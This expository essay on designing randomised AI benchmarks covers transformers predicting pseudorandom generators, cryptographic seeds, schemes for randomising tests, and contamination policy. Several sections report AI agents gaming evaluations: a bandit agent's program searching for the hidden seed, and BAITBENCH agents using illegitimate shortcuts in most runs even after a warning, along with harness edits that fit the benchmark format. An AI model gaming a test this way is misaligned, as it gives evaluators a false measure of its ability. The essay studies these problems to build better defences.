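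In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer networks on such generators. With *m* = 2<sup>16</sup>, about a million training sequences were enough for a network to make nearly perfect predictions after seeing 128 numbers. The table shows the results for larger values of *m*. The third column gives half the square root of *m*, roughly how many numbers a network had to see before it reached 90% accuracy.

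| *m* | Training sequences | Numbers needed | Accuracy at the end of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>18</sup> | 1.0 million | 256 | 99.1% |
| 2<sup>20</sup> | 4.2 million | 512 | 97.0% |
| 2<sup>22</sup> | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 92.6% |

The largest network had 52 million parameters, and its training set contained 5.4 billion numbers. The researchers started it from a network trained on a smaller *m* and mixed in some easier sequences, because from *m* = 2<sup>20</sup> upwards, networks that started from scratch and saw only the target generator barely improved in the time allowed.

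One network learned several kinds of generator together and exceeded 90% accuracy on each after 512 numbers. The sequences were unlabelled, but by the 128th number the network's internal activity clearly differed from one kind to another, so it had in effect identified the kind of generator from the output.

In another experiment, networks received only the first binary digit of each number from an ordinary LCG with *m* = 2<sup>16</sup>. They predicted the 256th digit correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 255 earlier digits contain enough information for this. There are 2<sup>14</sup> suitable values of *a*, 2<sup>15</sup> of *c* and 2<sup>16</sup> seeds, so 45 binary digits are enough to specify all three.

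Tao and Barkeshli say their results go beyond published attacks, which assume that the attacker knows *m* and *a*. Their networks are not given *a*, but each is trained for particular values of *m*, so *m* is not really unknown. Someone attacking NumPy's generator would also know *a*, because it is in the public code. An attack published in 2020 recovers that generator's 128-bit state from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. If the square-root pattern continued to that size, a network would need an input of about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> numbers.

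Training a network is an inefficient way to break a single small generator. By Tao and Barkeshli's formulas, the last stage of training at *m* = 2<sup>22</sup> took about 90 times as many operations as trying every combination of *a*, *c* and seed. Once trained, however, the network can predict any number of further sequences, using little computation for each.

*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a 17-layer transformer can carry out the steps of the Mersenne Twister, Python's standard generator. Like the hand-built BERT for SimpleLogic, this proof shows what a network can represent, which may be more than it would learn from examples. Li and Zeng also trained a network that imitated the Mersenne Twister with nearly perfect accuracy, but they measured this on the training data, so the network could have memorised the numbers.

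### General-purpose models with and without code

A chatbot hasn't been trained on a million pseudo-random sequences, but it may have learned the algebra that generates them. If it can't run code, its main difficulty is arithmetic. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a generator's code and a seed, and had to work through the code without running it. By the second number, the generator's internal state was so large that the models got the multiplication wrong.

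Some models from 2025 failed with much smaller numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *AICrypto* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao Seed 1.6 could not divide 14 by 44, mod 67. The answer is 46, because 44 × 46 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 67. This is the same kind of step as finding *a* from 19 and −5.

A program can do such a division in one line. Wang and colleagues let models run code on 150 code-breaking challenges, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 56% of them. Leading human contestants averaged 81% on the 100 challenges with available rankings. The challenges cover much more than random numbers, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

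A transcript in jia.je's *easy random 4* shows a model with tools working on an LCG challenge. The program prints the first seven outputs and uses the hundredth to hide a message, but keeps its 256-bit modulus *m* secret. Seven outputs give four multiples of *m* by the method above, which is usually enough to find *m*. The model recognised the LCG after reading the code, whereas the contestant on CTFtime had to infer the type of generator from the numbers.

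In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer a hidden rule from examples alone, though the rules were not random number generators. Each task had 200 examples labelled 0 or 1. GPT-5-Thinking saw half of them and wrote up to five programs to predict the labels, and the researchers kept the program that did best on the other half. The chosen programs were perfect on new examples in 10 of 13 tasks when the model could run code while it worked, and in one task when it could not.

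In one task, the label depended on whether ten secret positions in a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. When the model could run code, its program scored 100%, compared with 50.4% when it couldn't. The Mersenne Twister uses the same kind of rule, since each binary digit of its output depends on whether certain positions in its state contain an odd number of 1s. But its state has 19,937 digits, so we can't infer from success with 100 digits whether the model could recover that state.

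### How much a test question reveals

In these experiments, the networks saw the random number generator's output directly and in order. Test questions rarely show it that way, because a test generator usually turns its random numbers into names, small quantities or the layout of a grid, and may discard some that would make a bad question.

The numbers in one question about Sophie's toys carry about 27 bits of information. If a single run of Python's random number generator produced all the questions, and its starting state could have been anything, we would need the numbers from at least 750 questions to determine that state. We would also need to know the order in which the program made the questions. If the program started every question from a fresh, independent seed, there would be no continuing sequence to predict.

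### The assumption behind cryptographic generators

Designers of cryptographic generators want prediction to be infeasible even for someone who sees the raw output. The usual requirement is the next-bit test, in which an opponent sees some of the output bits and tries to predict the next one. A generator passes if no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, *n*. Its advantage over 50% does not count as noticeable if, as *n* grows, it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on for every fixed power.

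The limit on running time is essential, because a program with unlimited time could try every seed. Training and running a network take time too, so if a generator passes the test and has a long enough seed, no network of practical size should be able to predict it.

Cryptographers assume, without proof, that certain generators pass. Proving it for even one generator would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Confidence in a design comes from years of failed attempts to break it. Passing statistical tests is not enough, since large LCGs and PCGs pass BigCrush, a demanding set of such tests, without being designed to resist an attacker. Defeating one particular predictor is not enough either. *Pseudo-Random Number Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (De Bernardi, 2018) trained one network to produce numbers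 that a second network couldn't predict, but a better predictor might still succeed.

ChaCha is a widely used cipher that turns a secret key into a stream of random-looking bits, so it can serve as a generator with the key as its seed. It scrambles its state in 20 rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attack on a seven-round version would take about 2<sup>148</sup> steps. For AES, another standard cipher, the best attack on seven of its ten rounds would take about 2<sup>99</sup> steps.

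Fluri and colleagues also tested how well AI models can break cryptographic schemes. Five frontier models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes without a known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in the code rather than the design. Two models independently found a new way to recover the entire 128-bit key of SpoC, a candidate in a US standards competition. But in July 2026 the researchers described the hardest part of the benchmark, which includes weakened versions of AES and ChaCha, as "far from saturated".

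Singhal and colleagues included one task based on SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code, solved most of the other tasks perfectly, but its program for this one scored 50.1%.

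## Which ways of randomising a test hold up

If a generator draws its random numbers from a cryptographic source with a long secret seed, no model can realistically predict the next question. But a model that has learned the generator's regularities may still be able to answer it, because the seed only determines which questions appear in a test. The kinds of question that can appear, and how often, depend on the generator's code.

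### What a secret seed protects

Suppose a model has settled on a rule for answering, such as saying "yes" in the apple test whenever *x* is 6 or more. Its expected score is

Σ *P*(*q*) × *c*(*q*)

where the sum covers every possible question *q*, *P*(*q*) is the chance that the generator produces it, and *c*(*q*) is 1 if the rule answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The seed doesn't appear in the formula. It makes one test slightly easier or harder than another, but with 1,000 questions the score will rarely be more than 3 points from the expected 75.3%, however well the evaluator hides the seed.

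Keeping the seed secret is still useful, because a model that knew it could pick a rule that fits only the questions that seed generates, and its score would not measure how well it does on others. With a fresh secret seed, the score is a fair estimate of how often the model's rule works across all the questions the generator can produce, whether that rule is addition or a shortcut.

### Eight schemes compared

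The table rates eight ways of randomising a test against the four kinds of knowledge a model may have about a generator. "Yes" means this way of randomising stops the model from benefiting from that knowledge.

| Scheme | Surface regularities | Template and procedure | Seed or hidden values | Recognising the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | no | no | no | no |
| Shuffled order and identifiers | only those in the order or names | no | no | no |
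| Randomly sampled structures | partly | partly | no | no |
| Disguised symbols | only those tied to particular symbols | no | no | partly |
| Many hidden seeds from a cryptographic source | no | no | yes | no |
| Withheld generator | mostly, until it leaks | mostly, until it leaks | mostly, until it leaks | yes, until it leaks |
| Randomising after the answer | no | no | partly | no |
| Changes that alter the solution | partly | yes, for the old procedure | no | partly |

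Putting new names and numbers into a fixed template only prevents a model from reusing a remembered answer. The model can still solve every version of the problem about Sophie's toys with the same single subtraction step.

Shuffling removes a clue only if the clue is in the order or the names. Shuffling the columns would have defeated the exploit in which an agent assumed that earlier columns cause later ones. Koussios and colleagues randomly renumber the parts of every puzzle to prevent such exploits. But shuffling doesn't remove a clue like the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem, which stays the same in any order.

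Long random seeds make it infeasible to find the seed by searching, and using several seeds stops an agent from tuning its program to a single test. Neither measure protects against the other three kinds of knowledge.

If the answer is a rule or a program, the evaluator can randomise the test after the model has answered and run the answer again on the changed data. In SLR-Bench, renaming the trains exposes an answer that only lists train names, but a rule recovered from the seed would still pass. A new seed would not necessarily have stopped the bandit agent either, because its program searched for the seed while running and would have found any new seed among the 200,000 it tried.

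Changing a question so that it needs a different solution is the most direct defence against a memorised procedure, because the old procedure now gives a wrong answer. Recognising the original question can even make the model do worse. Such changes can also weaken surface regularities, as the near copies of SimpleLogic problems did. The defence is temporary, because a model can learn the new procedures once the altered questions are public.

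Withholding the generator prevents a model from learning from it, and makes a seed search much harder because the search needs the generator's code. This protection is incomplete because some patterns come from the subject itself. For example, adding rules to a logic problem can make more statements provable but never fewer. A model could therefore learn from a public generator that long lists of rules tend to mean the answer is "yes", and apply this to problems from a secret one.

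### Randomly sampled structures

A generator can draw the structure of the problem at random instead of filling slots in a template. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) does this with simple machines that read the letters a, b and c. Each machine has three internal states. Each letter moves it to a state, and each state outputs 1 ("accept") or 0 ("reject"). For example, a machine might count a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and add up the letters as it reads them. Its state is the remainder when the total is divided by 3, and it outputs 1 when the remainder is 0. The letters b, c, a, b, b would then produce 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

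In the prediction task, a model gets 30 letters and the outputs for the first 29, and has to give the last output. In the completion task, it gets 30 ten-letter strings that the machine accepts, and has to extend a new five-letter string so that the machine accepts it too. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Prediction | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every possible three-state machine | 96.4 | 100.0 |
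| Finding earlier matches for the last five symbols | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Best language model | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Simplest guess | 68.9 | 53.3 |

Among the language models, Qwen 2.5 7B did best at prediction and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at completion. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models learn poorly from examples of an unfamiliar language, though they tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

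The matching method matters more for test design. It finds earlier places where the same symbols occurred and copies what followed. It cannot track the machine's state, yet it beats the simplest guess by 24.6 points on prediction and 38.4 on completion. If the test is meant to show whether a model can work out the machine, random sampling leaves a large shortcut.

The shortcut exists because in many random machines, earlier letters soon stop affecting the state. In a three-state machine filled in at random, a given letter has a 1 in 9 chance of leading to the same state from all three. About 30% of such machines have at least one letter like this, and once it appears, the letters before it have no effect on what follows. The running-total machine has no such letter, so predicting it requires the whole string.

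Knowing the family of problems can also help. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the sequence and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's prediction accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, about the same as trying every machine. A model that had learned this in training could have a similar advantage on machines it had never seen. On the completion task, however, the same explanation lowered GPT-5's score to 66.0%, while a version about rooms connected by portals raised it to 87.5%. These figures come from only 30 machines.

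The family is also small, with only 78,786 machines, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some of the languages appeared in training data. With six states, there would be more than 50 trillion possible machines, even counting those that differ only in their state labels as one.

Random sampling fails more obviously if the type of structure gives away the answer. For *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) wrote four main generators of 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team", and the question is whether all of them can hold at once. One generator always links the conditions into a contradiction, so the answer is "no". The other three always produce solvable problems, so a model that recognised the generator would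 know the answer.

To prevent this, Es-sebbani and colleagues also ask for a solution whenever the model says that one exists. On the longest problems, with 200 conditions, Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 98.3% of the solvable problems but never gave a valid solution. It also said "yes" to 88.3% of the impossible ones, so its high score mostly reflects a habit of saying "yes". GPT-OSS-120B got 73.3% of the yes/no answers right and gave a valid solution in 23.3% of cases. The check doesn't test "no" answers, because a model that says "no" doesn't have to show the contradiction.

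Even a valid solution doesn't prove that a model searched for one. The problems with 200 conditions have a simple construction:

- Many conditions say "*p* is true or *p*′ is true", using one group of variables.
- Many others say "*q* is false or *q*′ is false", using a separate group.
- A single bridge condition says "*p*\* is false or *q*\* is true", using one variable from each group.

If no condition uses the same variable twice, we can make every *p* true except *p*\*, and every *q* false. The bridge holds because *p*\* is false, and any other condition that contains *p*\* holds because its other variable is true. A model that had learned this construction could solve a problem of any length by finding the bridge. The low scores suggest the tested models had not learned it, but the paper describes the generator in enough detail for a later model to learn it.

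The order of the conditions affected accuracy for all four generators. Shuffling them raised accuracy on one generator's tests, where the original order seems to have misled the models by grouping related conditions together. The wording mattered less as long as it was plain, and six templates gave similar results. But accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote the conditions as spy, heist or detective stories. Heavy rewording therefore makes a test harder as well as less familiar.

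### Disguised symbols

Disguising the symbols in a problem is meant to stop a model from relying on prior knowledge of the subject, while keeping the reasoning the same. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. A model that has already learned Welsh can solve a Welsh problem without working out the rules. The researchers therefore replaced the letters of each language to make as many as six disguised versions of each problem. Together with the originals, these versions contain 6,995 questions.

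The replacement can't be arbitrary. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" depends on the word's last vowel. It is -sız after a or ı, -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, and -süz after ö or ü.

Swapping the whole pair e/i with the pair o/u preserves the pattern. Replacing the vowels independently would break up the pairs and might make the problem unsolvable. So experts wrote replacement rules for each problem by hand, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample.

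The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems. On the disguised versions, the highest score was GPT-5's 0.48. GPT-5 scored 0.29 when only its worst result across versions counted for each question, though occasional slips also lower this score.

Khouja and colleagues give good evidence that knowledge of the languages explains part of the drop. On the harder problems, the disguise tended to lower scores more when the language was more widely spoken. Scores fell by 0.59 on both a Japanese problem and a Finnish one. They fell by a similar amount on five problems that had not yet appeared online, so the models weren't simply remembering published solutions.

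But strange spelling makes problems harder for people too. In a randomised trial with 172 people, performance on six of the easier problems was 5.7% lower with the disguise. Reasoning models lost 5.8% on the same problems, so the disguise may only have made the text of these problems unfamiliar. The drop of about 11 points on the whole benchmark is larger, but the researchers did not measure how much people lose on the harder problems.

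A change of notation alone can shift scores by this much. When Koussios and colleagues wrote their puzzles in a standard XML format instead of a compact list, the average accuracy of four models rose from 43.6% to 50.0%. A drop of a few points after a test is disguised is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a shortcut.

The disguise also doesn't change how a problem is solved. In an experiment with only two problems, Khouja and colleagues gave four models solution steps that their team had written for the original versions. The average score on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. A model that had memorised such steps from a published solution could benefit in the same way.

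### Auditing with simple predictors

A designer can look for shortcuts by training a simple predictor on surface features and comparing it with a trivial baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. Koussios and colleagues did this for PetriBench, whose puzzles ask what can eventually happen in a Petri net, a diagram in which "transitions" move tokens between "places". The researchers fitted a linear model to predict the answers to each type of question from the numbers of places, transitions, arrows and starting tokens. The table shows the model's gain over the baseline in percentage points.

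| Question | Gain |
|---|---|
| Does the number of tokens stay within a limit? | −3.83 |
| Can the system get stuck? | −4.83 |
| Is this transition permanently dead? | +4.00 |
| Can this transition always occur again later? | +2.50 |
| How many arrangements of tokens are reachable? | +0.08 |
| How few steps does it take to reach a target? | +1.08 |

Each of the four yes/no types has 600 questions, so luck alone would typically move accuracy by about 2 points in either direction. The 4-point gain might come from a weak clue or just chance. Either way, these counts don't reveal most of the answers.

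However, a linear model can miss a clue that lies in a combination of features, as the simple classifiers did with CLADDER's main shortcut. If the answer were "yes" exactly when the numbers of places and transitions were both odd or both even, the linear model's accuracy would stay near 50%, while a rule that checked both numbers would get everything right. PetriBench's counts also leave out how the arrows connect the places, which could contain a clue.

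A stronger predictor would find more shortcuts, but it might also learn the skill that the test is meant to measure. One solution is to train a strong predictor on questions with essential information removed. For PetriBench, an evaluator could scramble which places the arrows lead to and train a large network on many thousands of the damaged puzzles. Any accuracy above the trivial baseline would have to come from clues other than how the Petri net works. If the network didn't beat the baseline, that would rule out only the shortcuts it could learn from the information left in the puzzles.

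### Planting a shortcut

An audit of the generator doesn't show whether a particular model uses the generator's shortcuts. One way to find out is to plant a shortcut and remove it from a hidden test. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks in which an agent writes a program to predict a value from 50 numbers.

In one task, every row of data belongs to a source such as a particular user or device, and the value to predict is

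*y* = **β** · **x** + *b* + noise

Here **x** stands for the 50 numbers and **β** for a fixed set of weights that the program can learn. The offset *b* differs from source to source and does not depend on **x**. The public test uses the same sources as the training data, so a program can estimate *b* by averaging a source's earlier values. The hidden test uses new sources, so the program can't do this. A program that relies on the averages will do well on the public test and badly on the hidden one.

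Another task puts near copies of the public test rows in the training data. The last task is a control in which coin flips decide the right answers, so there is nothing to learn. The smallest version has only 20 public test rows, so an agent can get an impressive score by making many attempts. If it tried 50 random predictors and kept the best, that one would have about a 65% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right.

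Two AI judges examined runs by seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and concluded that 57.1% of the final programs used an illegitimate shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near copies and 16.3% for the control. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate after the warning is more informative, because the original instructions asked for the best public score and looking up a source's history is a reasonable way to get it.

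Prasad and colleagues also found that programs judged to use a shortcut did much worse on the hidden tests. In the two tasks with numerical answers, the typical error of these programs was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher for the other programs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

A benchmark designer could use the same idea to detect training on published questions. In the apple test, the published sample might use the name "Ana" mostly in questions whose answer is "yes", while the real test uses it equally often for both answers. A model that tended to answer "yes" to questions with "Ana" in the real test would almost certainly have learned this from the sample.

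### Removing cues that nobody planted

Most shortcuts are accidental, so an evaluator has to search for them. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a coding agent repeatedly edits a model's harness to raise its benchmark score. Testing the edited harness on new questions reveals tricks for particular questions, but not tricks that suit the format of the whole benchmark, because the new questions share that format. A secret seed doesn't protect against these tricks either, because the questions generated from it also have the same format.

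Their solution is to keep the questions and answers but change the format, then measure how much of the improvement survives. A second agent searches for format changes that destroy the improvement, and a program checks that the questions and answers are still the same. In one case, the edited harness included an instruction to track the units of every number, which raised accuracy by 8.16 points on 49 questions about US Treasury documents. When the search tool presented its results differently, the edited harness scored 5.10 points lower than the original.

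The researchers also created artificial bookkeeping tasks with known shortcuts that they could remove completely. The table gives accuracy in percent. HarnessEvolve is an existing method for improving a harness, and CHASE is their own method, which rejects edits whose benefit disappears when the format changes.

| Harness | Shortcuts present | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | 15.2 |
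| Improved by HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Improved by CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

Removing the shortcuts cut HarnessEvolve's score from 93.6% to 18.3%, but the original harness's score fell almost as far, so the drop alone doesn't show that HarnessEvolve had merely found the shortcuts. Either the model was already using them before anyone edited the harness, or removing them also made the tasks harder. The effect of the editing is the gain over the original harness, which for HarnessEvolve shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0 when the shortcuts were removed. For CHASE, the gain rose from 5.3 points to 23.1.

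There is much less evidence from real software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, after a change in the layout of the task descriptions and tool output, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points and CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. There were only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve's drop amounts to five attempts out of 105. Also, Zhu, Huang and colleagues can remove only the cues that their searching agent finds.

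### Should a generator be public?

Outsiders can audit a generator much more easily if they have its code, but developers can also train on what it produces. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the defences that work against it:

| Type | What reaches the model | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
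| Direct | the test question | keep the question private |
| Derivative | the documents behind the question | control the sources, or require combining several |
| Temporal | the outcome the model is asked to predict | ask about events that are still undecided |
| Distributional | the pattern that the questions share | alter the questions, or regenerate them from a published generator |
| Acquired | the answer, found during the test | isolate the model and review what it did |

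A private test set prevents only the direct type. This is consistent with the argument about secret seeds, since hiding the questions doesn't hide their pattern. But Angulo and colleagues also list regenerating the test from a published generator as a defence against learned patterns. Clarke and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that generated tests with public examples "may be incompatible with evaluating powerful machine learning models".

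On this point, the evidence favours Clarke and colleagues. They trained four open models on CLADDER's published questions, and all four then scored above 94% on newly generated ones. Regenerating the test did not stop the models from using the patterns they had learned, because the new questions had the same patterns. It would not have revealed the problem either. Angulo and colleagues recommend comparing a model's score on the original questions with its score on altered or regenerated ones, and they treat a difference within chance variation as no evidence of learned patterns. But a model trained on CLADDER would probably do equally well on the original and regenerated questions.

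Their comparison can work if the alterations go beyond what the generator normally produces, for example by keeping a CLADDER question's numbers but changing its causal graph. Outsiders can make such alterations much more easily if the generator is published. CLADDER's public code also allowed Clarke and colleagues to find the questions whose answer depends only on the word "not". If the code had been secret, only its owners could have found this flaw, and other researchers could not have repeated the tests.

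Clarke and colleagues suggest three alternatives. A generator could be faithful enough to its subject that all its patterns also hold in the real world, but they think this is unlikely unless real systems produce the data. Evaluators could keep both the generator and its questions secret, as some causal inference competitions have done. Failing that, evaluators should always compare a language model with a simpler model trained on the public data.

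Comparing against a simpler model takes little effort and prevents some false conclusions, as the random forest did for CLADDER. But beating the simpler model doesn't prove that a model reasons causally. The four open models beat the random forest after training, but they may just have learned the same patterns more thoroughly.

Koussios and colleagues published PetriBench's generator but warned that training on it could inflate later scores, and they recommended testing models on newly generated questions. New questions protect against remembered answers, but a model trained on the generator's output would still benefit from any patterns it had learned.

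A compromise is to publish one generator for practice and auditing, and to test with a second, secret one that uses different templates and sampling methods. The SimpleLogic experiments show that changing the sampling method can be very revealing. The evaluator could let independent auditors examine the secret generator and publish a fingerprint of its code and seeds, such as a SHA-256 hash. After retiring the test, the evaluator would release the code and seeds so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint and repeat the results. Until then, readers would have to trust the auditors.

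Evaluators should at least say which policy they follow. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 38 model reports and evaluation papers. Only 11% fully stated whether and how others could regenerate the test, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed about individual entries, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### How long a generator stays secret

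To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the provider's computers, which gives the provider the questions and its model's answers, but not the answer key. Whether the provider keeps or trains on them depends on its terms and settings, and outsiders can't easily check. Neither Clarke and colleagues nor Angulo and colleagues measure how long a generator stays secret under these conditions. Angulo and colleagues consider a private test compromised once it is reachable online, since an agent with web access could find it during an evaluation.

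A provider could get enough questions to train on from a single large test. Training on 2,000 questions raised all four open models above 80%, and Clarke and colleagues' test has almost five times as many. The provider would have to supply the answers itself, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning already gets 94.7% of them right, and an engineer could work out many of the templates by reading a few hundred questions. A provider that automatically collected conversations for training could also train on the test without intending to cheat.

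Evaluators can keep a test secret for longer by sending fewer questions. About 400, or 4% of the questions in Clarke and colleagues' test, are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points. They can also run open models on their own computers, so that the questions never leave those machines.

An evaluator could check for a leak by keeping a second secret generator in reserve and running the reserve test on its own hardware or under an agreement that the model's provider will delete the questions. Suppose the provider's old model scored the same on both generators. If its next model improved by 20 points on the generator already in use but by only 5 on the reserve, the provider probably trained on the earlier questions or something very similar.
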